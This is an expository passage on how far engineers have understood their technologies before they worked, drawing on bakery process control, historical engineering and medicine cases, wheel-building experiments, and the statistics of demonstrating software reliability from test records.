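T(water) = 3 × T(dough) − T(flour) − T(room) − F

F is a "friction factor" for the heat that kneading adds, and each bakery finds its own value by trial. If the flour is at 20 °C, the room is at 22 °C and F is 12, a baker who wants dough at 25 °C should use water at 75 − 54 = 21 °C. The bakery can reach stage four this way without any theory of heat or yeast. According to Bohn, stage four is also when a company can begin experiments to find out which variables matter most, since it can't test the effect of a variable it can't change.

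An explanation isn't necessary until stage seven, when the bakery may already have been selling consistent bread for years. Barta asks for one at Level 2, right after successful prediction.

Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, replaced the single scale with two. One grades control of a variable, from unknown through recognised, measurable, adjustable and capable to perfectly understood. The other grades knowledge of how one variable affects another, from ignorance through correlation, the direction of the effect, its size and a scientific model of it to complete knowledge. Bohn pictures a process as a network of variables and links, each with its own stage. He considers the top stage of both scales unreachable.

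This is a more accurate description than the original ladder, but it is hard to test whether higher stages cause better results. Bohn treats knowledge as something observers usually have to infer from performance because they cannot see it directly, and *Inside the Learning Curve* (2011) adapts this account from his earlier article. His 2005 case study is of the Italian gunmaker Beretta, where rework fell from 80 per cent of all work under the system introduced in 1810 to 0.5 per cent under the computer-integrated system of 1987. Bohn has few records of what the early gunmakers knew, so he infers much of it from what they could make. The fall in rework therefore isn't independent evidence of the effect of knowledge, and Beretta also had much better machines by 1987.

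### Two bakers on two ladders

A bread factory supervisor might keep every batch of dough within half a degree of the target and know exactly how much to shorten the rise when a batch is too warm, yet be unable to explain why warm dough rises faster. The supervisor's understanding would be at stage six on Bohn's original scale but only Level 1 on Barta's.

The chemist can explain that yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and that gluten, a stretchy network of proteins, traps the gas. The enzymes that drive the process work faster as the dough warms, until heat destroys them, so the chemist can work out that dough will rise slowly in a refrigerator. That puts the chemist at Level 2, or at Level 3 if they could rediscover it all. But the chemist has no kitchen thermometer and gets dough of a different temperature every time, which puts them at stage two as a producer of bread.

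A defender of Bohn's original scale could place the chemist at stage seven, for knowing why. But stage seven would then no longer include the abilities of stages four and five, and the eight stages would not form a ladder. Bohn's later version handles the case better because it has separate scales for control and relationships. The supervisor is ahead on control, being "capable" where the chemist has only "recognised" the variable. On relationships, the chemist is ahead, with a scientific model of what the variable does, while the supervisor knows the size of its effect.

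The scales also start and end at different points. Barta's Level 0 is for people who can say "gluten development" and nothing more, and Bohn has no stage for them. Barta has no level for people who have never heard of a variable that is ruining their bread, though a commenter suggested calling this level −1. At the top, some people reach Barta's demanding Level 3 in some subjects, but nobody reaches Bohn's stage eight.

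One baker can also be at several of Bohn's stages at once, because the stages apply to individual variables rather than to a bakery as a whole. The American Bakers Association's *How Education and Training Reduce Manufacturing Challenges* explains that flour changes from crop to crop and from miller to miller, so bakeries constantly have to adjust the amount of water in the dough. A mixer operator who judges the water by feel may be at stage two for the flour and stage five for the temperature.

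Even skilled people may not agree on why things go wrong. Snack Food & Wholesale Bakery's *Protecting Bakery Profits Through Effective Training* describes a large American biscuit company that tried in 1986 to record its master bakers' expertise in software before they retired. The company gave up after months of trials, partly because the bakers could not agree on the steps for troubleshooting particular problems. This fits Bohn's later remark that knowing what to do without knowing why is not enough to find faults.

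### Why some people cannot be ranked

Mathematicians call an ordering partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Understanding seems to be like this. Let Q(A) be the set of relevant questions about a device that person A can answer correctly. A natural rule is that A understands the device at least as well as B if

Q(B) ⊆ Q(A)

In words, A can answer everything that B can. If each can answer something that the other can't, the rule does not rank them.

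A technician who repairs bakery ovens can say what will happen if the temperature sensor fails or a heating element burns out. A baker may not know that the oven has a sensor, but can say what will happen if somebody loads forty cold loaves at once, opens the door every few minutes, or switches to a wetter dough. The technician knows more about the inside of the oven, while the baker knows more about its surroundings. A bakery needs both of them to prevent burnt bread or a fire. To give each of them a single score, someone has to decide how much a question about sensors should count relative to one about dough, which brings back the problem of weights.

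Pairs of factories that cannot be ranked are very common in Bohn's networks. Suppose a process has ten variables, each at one of the five stages below the unreachable one. One factory is ahead of another only if it is at least as high on every variable. If the stages were random, the chance that a given factory was at least as high as another would be 0.6 for each variable and 0.6¹⁰ for all ten. Either factory could be the one ahead, so about 1.2 per cent of pairs could be ranked. The true share is probably much higher, because a company that measures one thing well tends to measure others well, but it would still be unusual for one factory to match or beat another on all ten variables.

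A commenter raised a similar objection to Barta's levels. The commenter could explain why the pitch of a passing car changes and did not know the formula, but could probably derive it with some time and a computer. The commenter argued that the levels could not form a straight line if Level 2 required the equation and Level 3 did not. Barta answered that Level 1 requires only a model that works, and that completing the levels out of order is conceivable but should be extremely unusual. But completing them out of order may be quite common, since many educated people know that yeast gives off gas and gluten traps it, yet could not predict within an hour when a particular dough will be ready.

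### The curve-fitter and the physicist

Another commenter asked where Barta would put somebody who has fitted good curves to many observations of baseballs. Such a person might predict where the next ball will land better than somebody with a deep understanding of physics. The commenter suggested Level 1, because the curves work but the person can't say why, and Barta agreed. Someone else then drew the awkward conclusion that some people at Level 1 will predict better than some at Level 2 or 3.

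A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Without air, a ball that leaves the bat at speed v and angle θ travels a distance of

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where g is the strength of gravity. At 45 m/s and 35°, this is 194 m. A real baseball hit like that goes only about 120 m, because the air slows it down. A physicist can include the air, but needs to know how strongly it drags on a spinning ball with raised seams, and has to get that number from measurements. A practised fielder has in effect already made them.

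On the Moon, the fielder's experience would be useless. There is no air, and gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so the formula gives almost 1.2 km. The physicist's understanding therefore covers a wider range of conditions, but the curve-fitter's predictions are more accurate within a narrow one. The rule for Q(A) and Q(B) doesn't rank this pair either.

The baker's rule for water temperature has the same strengths and weaknesses. It gives equal weight to the temperatures of the flour, the water and the room, but warming 1 kg of flour by a degree takes about 1.8 kJ, and warming the 600 g of water that might go with it takes about 2.5 kJ. If the flour comes from a cold store at 10 °C instead of 20 °C, the rule raises the water temperature by 10 degrees. The heat calculation gives only about 7, so the dough made by the rule would be about 1.7 °C too warm. On an ordinary day the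 rule may still be more accurate, because the baker has adjusted F until the dough came out right, while the heat calculation ignores the heat that the bowl and the air absorb.

Barta's scale can withstand the objection if it measures how coherent a person's knowledge is rather than how well they predict. Someone choosing a machine operator would then need to know each candidate's record as well as their level on the scale.

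### Why people cannot score themselves

The easiest way to place people on any scale is to ask them. Alstete (2007), in *An assessment of knowledge growth stages in organizations*, asked employees at 50 companies where their own organisation stood on Bohn's eight-stage scale, where their competitors stood and what the ideal would be. The answers put the companies between stage three and stage four. They show what employees believed about their companies, but they are weak evidence of what the companies knew, especially as Bohn's stages apply to single variables and a company has thousands.

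One reason to distrust such answers is that people tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), a study of why some people are more prone to the illusion than others, describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.

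For four of the items, participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated themselves lower on the same scale after writing the explanations than they had before.

Rozenblit and Keil used variations of the method to test other kinds of knowledge. People overestimated how well they knew facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as how to cook pasta, but by less than they did for mechanisms. This difference counts against the idea that people are simply overconfident about everything, or that any difficult task lowers their confidence.

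A statistical effect can also look like an illusion of understanding, because people who give themselves an unusually high mark tend to give a more ordinary one next time. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) notes that this tendency accounts for part of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which non-experts overestimate their own skills, and that researchers disagree about how large a part. The tendency would not obviously explain why marks fall further for zips than for capitals.

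The wording of the question may explain some of the drop. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. English encourages this confusion because "How does this work?" can also be a request for instructions, as when someone is trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. People rate their understanding lower when the question makes clear that it is about the mechanism. If participants in the original experiments first rated their ability to use a zip, and realised only later that the question was about how its teeth work, their ratings would fall even if they had never been wrong about what they could do. This would still be a problem for anyone who wants a score, because the result would depend on how participants read the question.

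Later researchers found the illusion in both novice and expert adults, and in children. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and also had adults rate the children's explanations. The effect extends beyond devices to political policies. Philip Fernbach and three colleagues, whose summary Kling reproduces in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked people to explain in detail how policies would work. Afterward, participants thought they understood the policies less well and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for supporting a policy did not have these effects. A manager who asks engineers to justify their confidence in a machine may therefore get only a long list of reasons, whereas asking them to explain the machine step by step might lead them to correct an overestimate of their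 understanding.

Scientists may be affected too. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Petri Ylikoski argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate their understanding in the same way. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about zips, because Ylikoski reasons mainly from experiments on ordinary people.

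In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions. All explanations are incomplete, since nobody can know every cause and condition, and a scientist who treats an explanation as provisional has no illusion about it. On this view, the supervisor who says "I can hold the temperature, but I have no idea what yeast does" has a gap in understanding but rates that understanding accurately. Someone else has to ask for an explanation to distinguish this supervisor from a colleague who has the same gap but claims to know all about yeast.

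## How much did engineers understand before their technologies worked?

According to one argument about artificial intelligence, the bakery supervisor who controls dough without knowing what yeast does is an exception in the history of technology. Grace and colleagues, writing for the research group AI Impacts, set it out in four premises:

- People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
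- Developers made the AI systems of 2024 by repeatedly modifying random systems until they behaved as desired, so the developers don't understand the mechanisms these systems use.
- Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
- If such systems are powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic.

Grace and colleagues add two counterarguments. First, developing technology without understanding its mechanisms may not be so rare, since drug developers seem to rely heavily on trial and error. Second, the argument is about how likely something is to go wrong, not how much harm would follow, so it doesn't show that humanity as a whole is in danger.

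The historical premise is hard to test as stated because inventors often understood a machine at one level of description but not at another.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down and worked the pump through a rocking beam.

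Scientists could already explain that stroke. Evangelista Torricelli had discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke had built the first vacuum pump soon afterwards. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), a Nobel lecture in economics, presents the steam engine as a result of this work, although historians aren't sure how much of it Newcomen had read. Anyone who knew the air pressure p and the piston's area A could calculate the greatest possible force, F = pA. The cylinder at Dudley was about 53 cm across, so the force was at most 101,000 Pa × 0.22 m², or about 22,000 N, the weight of 2.3 tonnes. The engine produced roughly half of this because its vacuum was poor.

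Nobody could explain how much work a given amount of coal ought to do. Newcomen's engines turned only about half a per cent of the coal's energy into useful work. In the 1760s the Scottish instrument maker James Watt found where much of the rest went. The jet of cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke, and much of the next steam condensed while reheating it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which cut coal use by more than half. He needed mechanistic understanding and careful measurements to do this, but not a correct theory of heat.

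That theory began with the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, and other physicists completed it around 1850. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

η = 1 − Tc / Th

where Th and Tc are the absolute temperatures of the hot steam and the cold condenser. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the limit is 19 per cent. With steam at 200 °C, it is 36 per cent. Carnot could also answer what-if questions that had puzzled builders, such as whether alcohol vapour would do better than steam. It wouldn't raise the limit, which depends only on the temperatures. He got this right while treating heat as an indestructible fluid, which it is not.

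Builders improved steam engines without waiting for a theory of how they worked. From 1811, engineers at the Cornish mines published monthly records of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. They copied what worked, especially the use of higher-pressure steam, and roughly tripled the average amount raised per bushel within about thirty years.

Engineers can understand a machine well enough to make it efficient without understanding how it will fail. In 1865, some fifteen years after physicists had settled the main laws of thermodynamics, the boilers of the American riverboat *Sultana* exploded, and more than a thousand people died. To prevent explosions, engineers also had to know about corrosion, sticking valves and the strength of riveted iron, which those laws don't cover.

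### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

When Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, designed their early gliders, they calculated the lift L from a formula already in use:

L = k S V² C

S is the area of the wing and V is the speed of the air. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers usually set k at 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), a value they attributed to the eighteenth-century English engineer John Smeaton. The brothers took C from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected.

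That autumn they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box about 1.8 m long, with a fan at one end and balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. One balance compared the lift on a small metal wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates. Since k and V affect both forces equally, the brothers could calculate C from the ratio without knowing k or V. They tested up to 200 shapes. From their glider flights they also worked out that k was about 0.0033, so the usual value overstated lift by half. Lilienthal's table was roughly right for the wing he had measured, but the brothers' wing had a different shape. Their 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings and flew much as they had calculated.

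General laws were little help to the Wright brothers. Physicists had known the equations of fluid motion since the 1840s, but nobody could solve them for a wing, and the theories needed to calculate lift appeared only between 1902 and about 1918. The brothers' knowledge of wings was therefore empirical, but they had a mechanistic understanding of control. They steered by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, discovered that the extra drag on that side could swing the nose the wrong way, and fixed this with a movable rudder.

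The Wright brothers' understanding of their propellers doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. They treated each blade as a wing travelling along a spiral and calculated its thrust from their wind tunnel data. They could predict the thrust before observing it, as someone with first-principles understanding can, but they started from a table of measurements.

The Wright brothers also limited the danger from what they didn't understand. Lilienthal had died in 1896 after losing control of a glider. The brothers first flew their gliders as kites, then rode them low over soft sand, and added an engine only once they could steer. Despite these precautions, a propeller cracked in flight in 1908, and the crash badly injured Orville and killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

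### Durand and Lesley's propellers

French experimenters, who began at about the same time as the Wrights, did less theoretical analysis and mostly had to choose between designs by trying to fly them, according to the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In his view, calculations and wind tunnel tests let the Wrights skip many of these flight trials.

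Vincenti calls one such shortcut "parameter variation". Engineers measure a device's performance while systematically changing the quantities that define its design or working conditions. Smeaton did this with model waterwheels in the 1750s. Vincenti's main example is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University in 1916, when no theory could predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for designers.

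Durand and Lesley started with 48 model propellers about 0.9 m across. They chose three values for the pitch, which is how far a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood. They combined these with two versions each of four other features, such as the width of the blade (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48). In a wind tunnel they measured the thrust T that each model produced and the power P that it took to turn it, and calculated its efficiency:

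η = TV / P

They used a law of similarity to apply the results to full-size propellers. Two propellers of the same shape should have the same efficiency if they have the same value of J = V/(nD), where V is the airspeed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. A 2.7 m propeller turning 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 45 m/s has a J of 0.67. To match it, a 0.9 m model in a wind of 20 m/s has to turn about 33 times a second. A designer could then read the efficiency of the full-size propeller off a chart.

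This chart is better than the crane driver's because its makers knew why the scaling worked and could say where it might fail. For instance, the law doesn't account for air compressing at high speed. If the full-size propeller turned 40 times a second at 72 m/s, J would still be 0.67, but its blade tips would move at about the speed of sound, where efficiency drops sharply. The model's tips would move at less than a third of that speed, so the tunnel test would not show the drop.

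Vincenti concludes that engineers produce knowledge of their own and don't merely apply what scientists tell them. Parameter variation gave designers usable figures without an adequate theory, though choosing those five features to vary still took some understanding. Sometimes engineers managed with even less understanding. The makers of the American B-24 bomber adopted a wing section whose inventor, David Davis, had no adequate theory of why it worked.

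### Aspirin before its mechanism

In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone, having tried powdered willow bark on about fifty people, reported that it relieved agues, or recurring fevers. He expected it to work because willows grow in damp places, where agues were common, and he believed that remedies often lie close to the causes of disease. His reasoning was wrong, but willow bark does contain a substance that the body turns into salicylic acid, a close relative of aspirin.

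Chemists at the German company Bayer made a pure form of aspirin in 1897. They knew the structure of the molecule and how to produce it. Doctors soon knew that it reduced pain and fever, but nobody knew what it did inside the body.

Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* dates the explanation of how aspirin works to 1995. The more usual date is 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops tissues from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and inflammation. In 1995 researchers in Chicago worked out the structure of the enzyme involved and showed how aspirin blocks it. The delay was therefore 74 or 98 years, depending on whether the explanation must reach the level of atoms.

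Doctors found an important new use for aspirin without either discovery. In the 1940s Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after he took out their tonsils bled heavily. He guessed that aspirin prevented clots and began recommending it to men as protection against heart attacks. The mechanism later explained why a small daily dose is enough. Aspirin permanently disables the enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that start clots, and platelets can't replace it.

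No one learned of a rare danger of aspirin from Vane's discovery of how the drug works. Nine years later, around 1980, American researchers found a link between aspirin and Reye's syndrome, an often fatal disease of the brain and liver that can follow flu or chickenpox. They found it by using records of who had fallen ill to compare sick children with others.

Medicine has many similar cases. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) points out that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, before anyone had discovered viruses and when the leading theory was that bad-smelling fumes spread disease. Even now, the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Scherer thinks people can reasonably take such drugs because regulators demand thorough tests before approving them. Grace and colleagues are therefore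 right, in the case of medicine, to doubt that technologies rarely work without people understanding their mechanisms.

### Whether know-how runs out

Even if people can invent something without knowing why it works, they may need to know why to keep improving it. This idea is part of Mokyr's theory of economic growth, which the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains for general readers. Mokyr divides useful knowledge into prescriptive knowledge, which is the instructions, drawings or recipes for making something work, and propositional knowledge, which describes the regularities in nature that show why it works. This is similar to the division between empirical knowledge and mechanistic understanding, except that Mokyr's propositional knowledge also includes reliable regularities that nobody can yet explain.

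In this account, people before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to build on. They couldn't tell which changes were worth trying, and some wasted their efforts on perpetual motion machines or on turning other metals into gold. According to an Econlib discussion of Mokyr's work, know-how can reach a dead end, but many innovations of the Industrial Revolution still depended on it, including the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed by tinkering.

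The Nobel Prize paper gives steel as an example of progress through explanation, because steelmakers came to understand how oxygen removes carbon from molten pig iron. The history of Henry Bessemer's process supports Mokyr's view even better. In 1856 Bessemer announced that he could make steel by blowing air through molten iron. Companies that bought licences got brittle metal because their ore contained phosphorus. Bessemer's ore contained very little, and he didn't know that his process depended on this. Once chemists had identified the cause, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist worked out in the 1870s how to line the vessel with a material that helped remove the phosphorus.

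An explanation can also help an inventor persuade others. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis saw that far fewer mothers died in childbirth if hospital staff washed their hands. The Nobel Prize paper suggests that other doctors might have listened sooner if he could have shown them the bacteria responsible.

Broader evidence comes from incomes, which barely grew in Sweden and Britain between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, despite inventions such as the printing press. Over the past 200 years they have grown by around 1.5 per cent a year, enough to multiply them about twentyfold. These figures fit Mokyr's theory, but they do not show how much of the growth came from explanation, because he also attributes growth to Britain's skilled artisans and to a society more open to change. The Cornish engines count against the strongest version of his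 claim, since their builders made rapid progress for decades with hardly any theory of heat. But the builders did not know how much further they could improve the engines, which they could have learned from Carnot's theory.

Mokyr does not think that explanation always comes first. He describes a loop in which better instruments lead to better science, which leads to better technology. For example, Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lenses of 1830 let scientists see bacteria clearly.

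### Improving a wheel without understanding it

It is hard to tell from history how much understanding contributed to an improvement, because nobody tested what the Cornish engineers knew about physics. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that measured improvement and understanding separately.

Students in Lille each had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions. The students worked in chains of five, and each saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

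A physicist can derive part of the answer. A balanced wheel accelerates at

a = g sin α / (1 + I / (mr²))

where g is the strength of gravity, α is the slope of the track, m is the wheel's mass and r is the distance from its centre to the point where it touches the track. I is the moment of inertia, which is smaller when the weights are near the middle, so a compact wheel is faster. An unbalanced wheel can also get a better start if its centre of mass begins high up.

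Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. This cut the time for a run from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the best possible time was a little over 23. The students' understanding did not improve. The first students averaged 4.60 out of 10 on the test and the fifth averaged 4.47, while guessing would have produced about 3.3.

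In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited half of the correct theory did better on questions about that half and worse on questions about the other, probably because the theory led them to try only the kinds of wheel it favoured.

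François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon, who believe that people improve technology largely by reasoning about how it works, suspected that the test was flawed. Their own account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that students in Lille could answer "no difference" for any pair, which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be correct about equally often would have lost roughly a third of their marks. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The flaw in the first test lowered everyone's score, so it doesn't by itself explain why later students did no better than earlier ones, but it would have made a small improvement harder to detect.

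*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster, but scores on the test of paired wheels were unrelated to speed. However, people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories, and the theories improved over the first four people in each chain. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare them. A weakness of their own measure is that everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement may have come from copying.

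Even the students in Lille did not search at random. Four weights with 12 positions each allow 20,736 arrangements, and a chain of students had only 25 attempts. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin observes that students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse, and argues that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence favours learning from others as the main cause of improvement. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd grant that people reason about technology in complex ways, but argue that acquiring such skills alone would take a person too much time and energy.

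The dispute is therefore mostly about how much understanding people need. The experiments show that a group can get close to the best design while its members have large gaps in their understanding. But the wheel has only two properties that matter, it can't injure anyone, and a failed attempt takes less than a minute. The results provide little evidence about technologies that are slow or dangerous to test.

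### Whether every technology rests on an explanation

De Jong and De Haro claim that every technology rests on some explanation, even if only an implicit one, and that the explanation can be simple or advanced depending on how complex the artefact is. The claim that there is always an explanation is easier to accept for some technologies than for others. It is easy to accept for laptops, because their designers rely on the physics of semiconductors.

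Aspirin is a harder case. If the explanation must correctly describe how the drug relieves pain, nobody had one for at least 74 years, and the claim is false. If a mistaken or very rough explanation is enough, Stone's idea about damp places would count, and so would a student's hunch about the wheel. The claim is then nearly always true, but it no longer distinguishes someone who understands a technology from someone who has a wrong theory about a technology that works. De Jong and De Haro could reply that Bayer's chemists had a correct explanation of how to make the molecule. They did, but making the molecule is a different phenomenon from relieving pain.

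The same ambiguity affects the premise that people have largely developed technology by understanding mechanisms. Newcomen's successors could explain what each part of an engine was for, because they had put it there. The premise holds for most machines at that level, but explanations in terms of heat, lift or enzymes were often found long after the products were in use. The comparison with AI therefore depends on which level is relevant. The cases also give only mixed support to the claim that ignorance of mechanisms makes harm more likely. Bessemer's customers suffered from a gap in his knowledge, but the *Sultana*'s boilers exploded and aspirin harmed children after scientists had found the explanations people usually look for.

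### Intellectual debt and alchemy

Zittrain, a law professor, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they learn that something works but postpone finding out why. He compares it to technical debt, the future work created by hasty changes to software. Like borrowing money, taking on intellectual debt can be sensible. Zittrain says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown.

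One worry is that people who can't explain why a technology works can't easily predict what it will do in unusual situations, as Bessemer's licensees found. Another is that unexplained technologies can interact. Twenty drugs can be combined in 190 pairs and in more than a million ways overall, so nobody can test every combination, and doctors discover some bad interactions only after the drugs are on sale. Zittrain worries most that companies will settle for answers that work, especially from machine learning, and that research money will move away from the scientists who might have explained them.

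His example of two Amazon booksellers fits his argument less well than the drugs do. In 2011 both sellers set prices automatically, one at 0.9983 times the other's price and the other at 1.27059 times the first one's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and an ordinary book about flies reached $1.7 million. Both rules were so simple that a biologist worked them out from a few days of prices. The sellers failed to consider how the rules would act together, a mistake people can make even when everyone understands each part.

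Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the riskiest. Nobody needs to know why a computer-generated pizza recipe tastes good, but relying on unexplained recommendations for medical treatment could be dangerous.

In his Quanta Magazine column *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf is more relaxed about the same history. The AI researcher Ali Rahimi had criticised deep learning as a collection of tricks, comparing it to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that many fields go through a phase of trial and error, overconfidence and poor understanding. Dijkgraaf defends such phases because theory can grow out of practice. His best example is thermodynamics, which emerged from a century of work on steam engines. Shipbuilders improved their hulls for thousands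 of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion. He adds that alchemy itself now looks like a useful and perhaps necessary step towards chemistry.

Dijkgraaf does not recommend staying in that phase. Alchemists promised far more than they achieved, and he sees similar overconfidence in algorithms today. Like Zittrain, he accepts that people will use things before they can explain them, and wants the explanation to follow. But he expects tinkering to give way to consolidation, as it has before, while Zittrain fears that nobody will have enough reason to look for the explanation.

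Dijkgraaf's examples can't settle this, because he chose crafts that eventually got a theory. People who use a technology before its theory exists can't know how long the theory will take, or whether it will come at all. A mine owner who bought a Newcomen engine in 1750 could not have known that Carnot's theory was more than seventy years away.

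## Can a technology be shown safe from its operating record alone?

A mine owner considering buying a Newcomen engine could ask his neighbours how often theirs broke down. Their answers would have been part of the engine's operating record, the evidence of how a system has behaved in tests and in use. How much a record proves can be calculated, and it depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be.

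### The 3/n bound

Suppose that each trial of a device fails with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened in the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

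Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 parachutes open one after another, the 95 per cent upper limit on their failure rate is 1 per cent, which is still too high to reassure most skydivers. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The limit means only that parachutes with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time.

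The same formula works for hours of operation. A common target for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. To show this from the operating record alone, engineers need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. A single unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand units would take about 340 years. If one of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

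*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the target is reasonable, though it may look absurdly strict. In a fleet of 1000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### What the 1993 papers concluded

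Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software was this reliable. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

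Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, Nagel and Skrivan recorded this for six programs. One failed on 98 per cent of inputs after they removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after six. Butler and Finelli extended these trends to their own target and found that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs which cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5000 years of running.

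Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that inputs that are hard for one team to handle correctly are often hard for the others too.

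Butler and Finelli also show how a long, clean test of such a system can mislead people. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A 100-year test would probably not include a joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

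t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. They concluded that even if engineers built software that met the aviation target, nobody would know it until the software had been in use for a very long time.

One suggestion is to design systems that rely less heavily on software. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for example, assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so they required stations to have separate safety mechanisms as well. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000, and running that many is often feasible.

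In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still considered the basic message of their earlier work valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this raised the question of whether the simulator and the method for judging the program's answers could be trusted. They also objected that many readers thought they had claimed a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could prove. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

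### Shortening the test with engineering evidence

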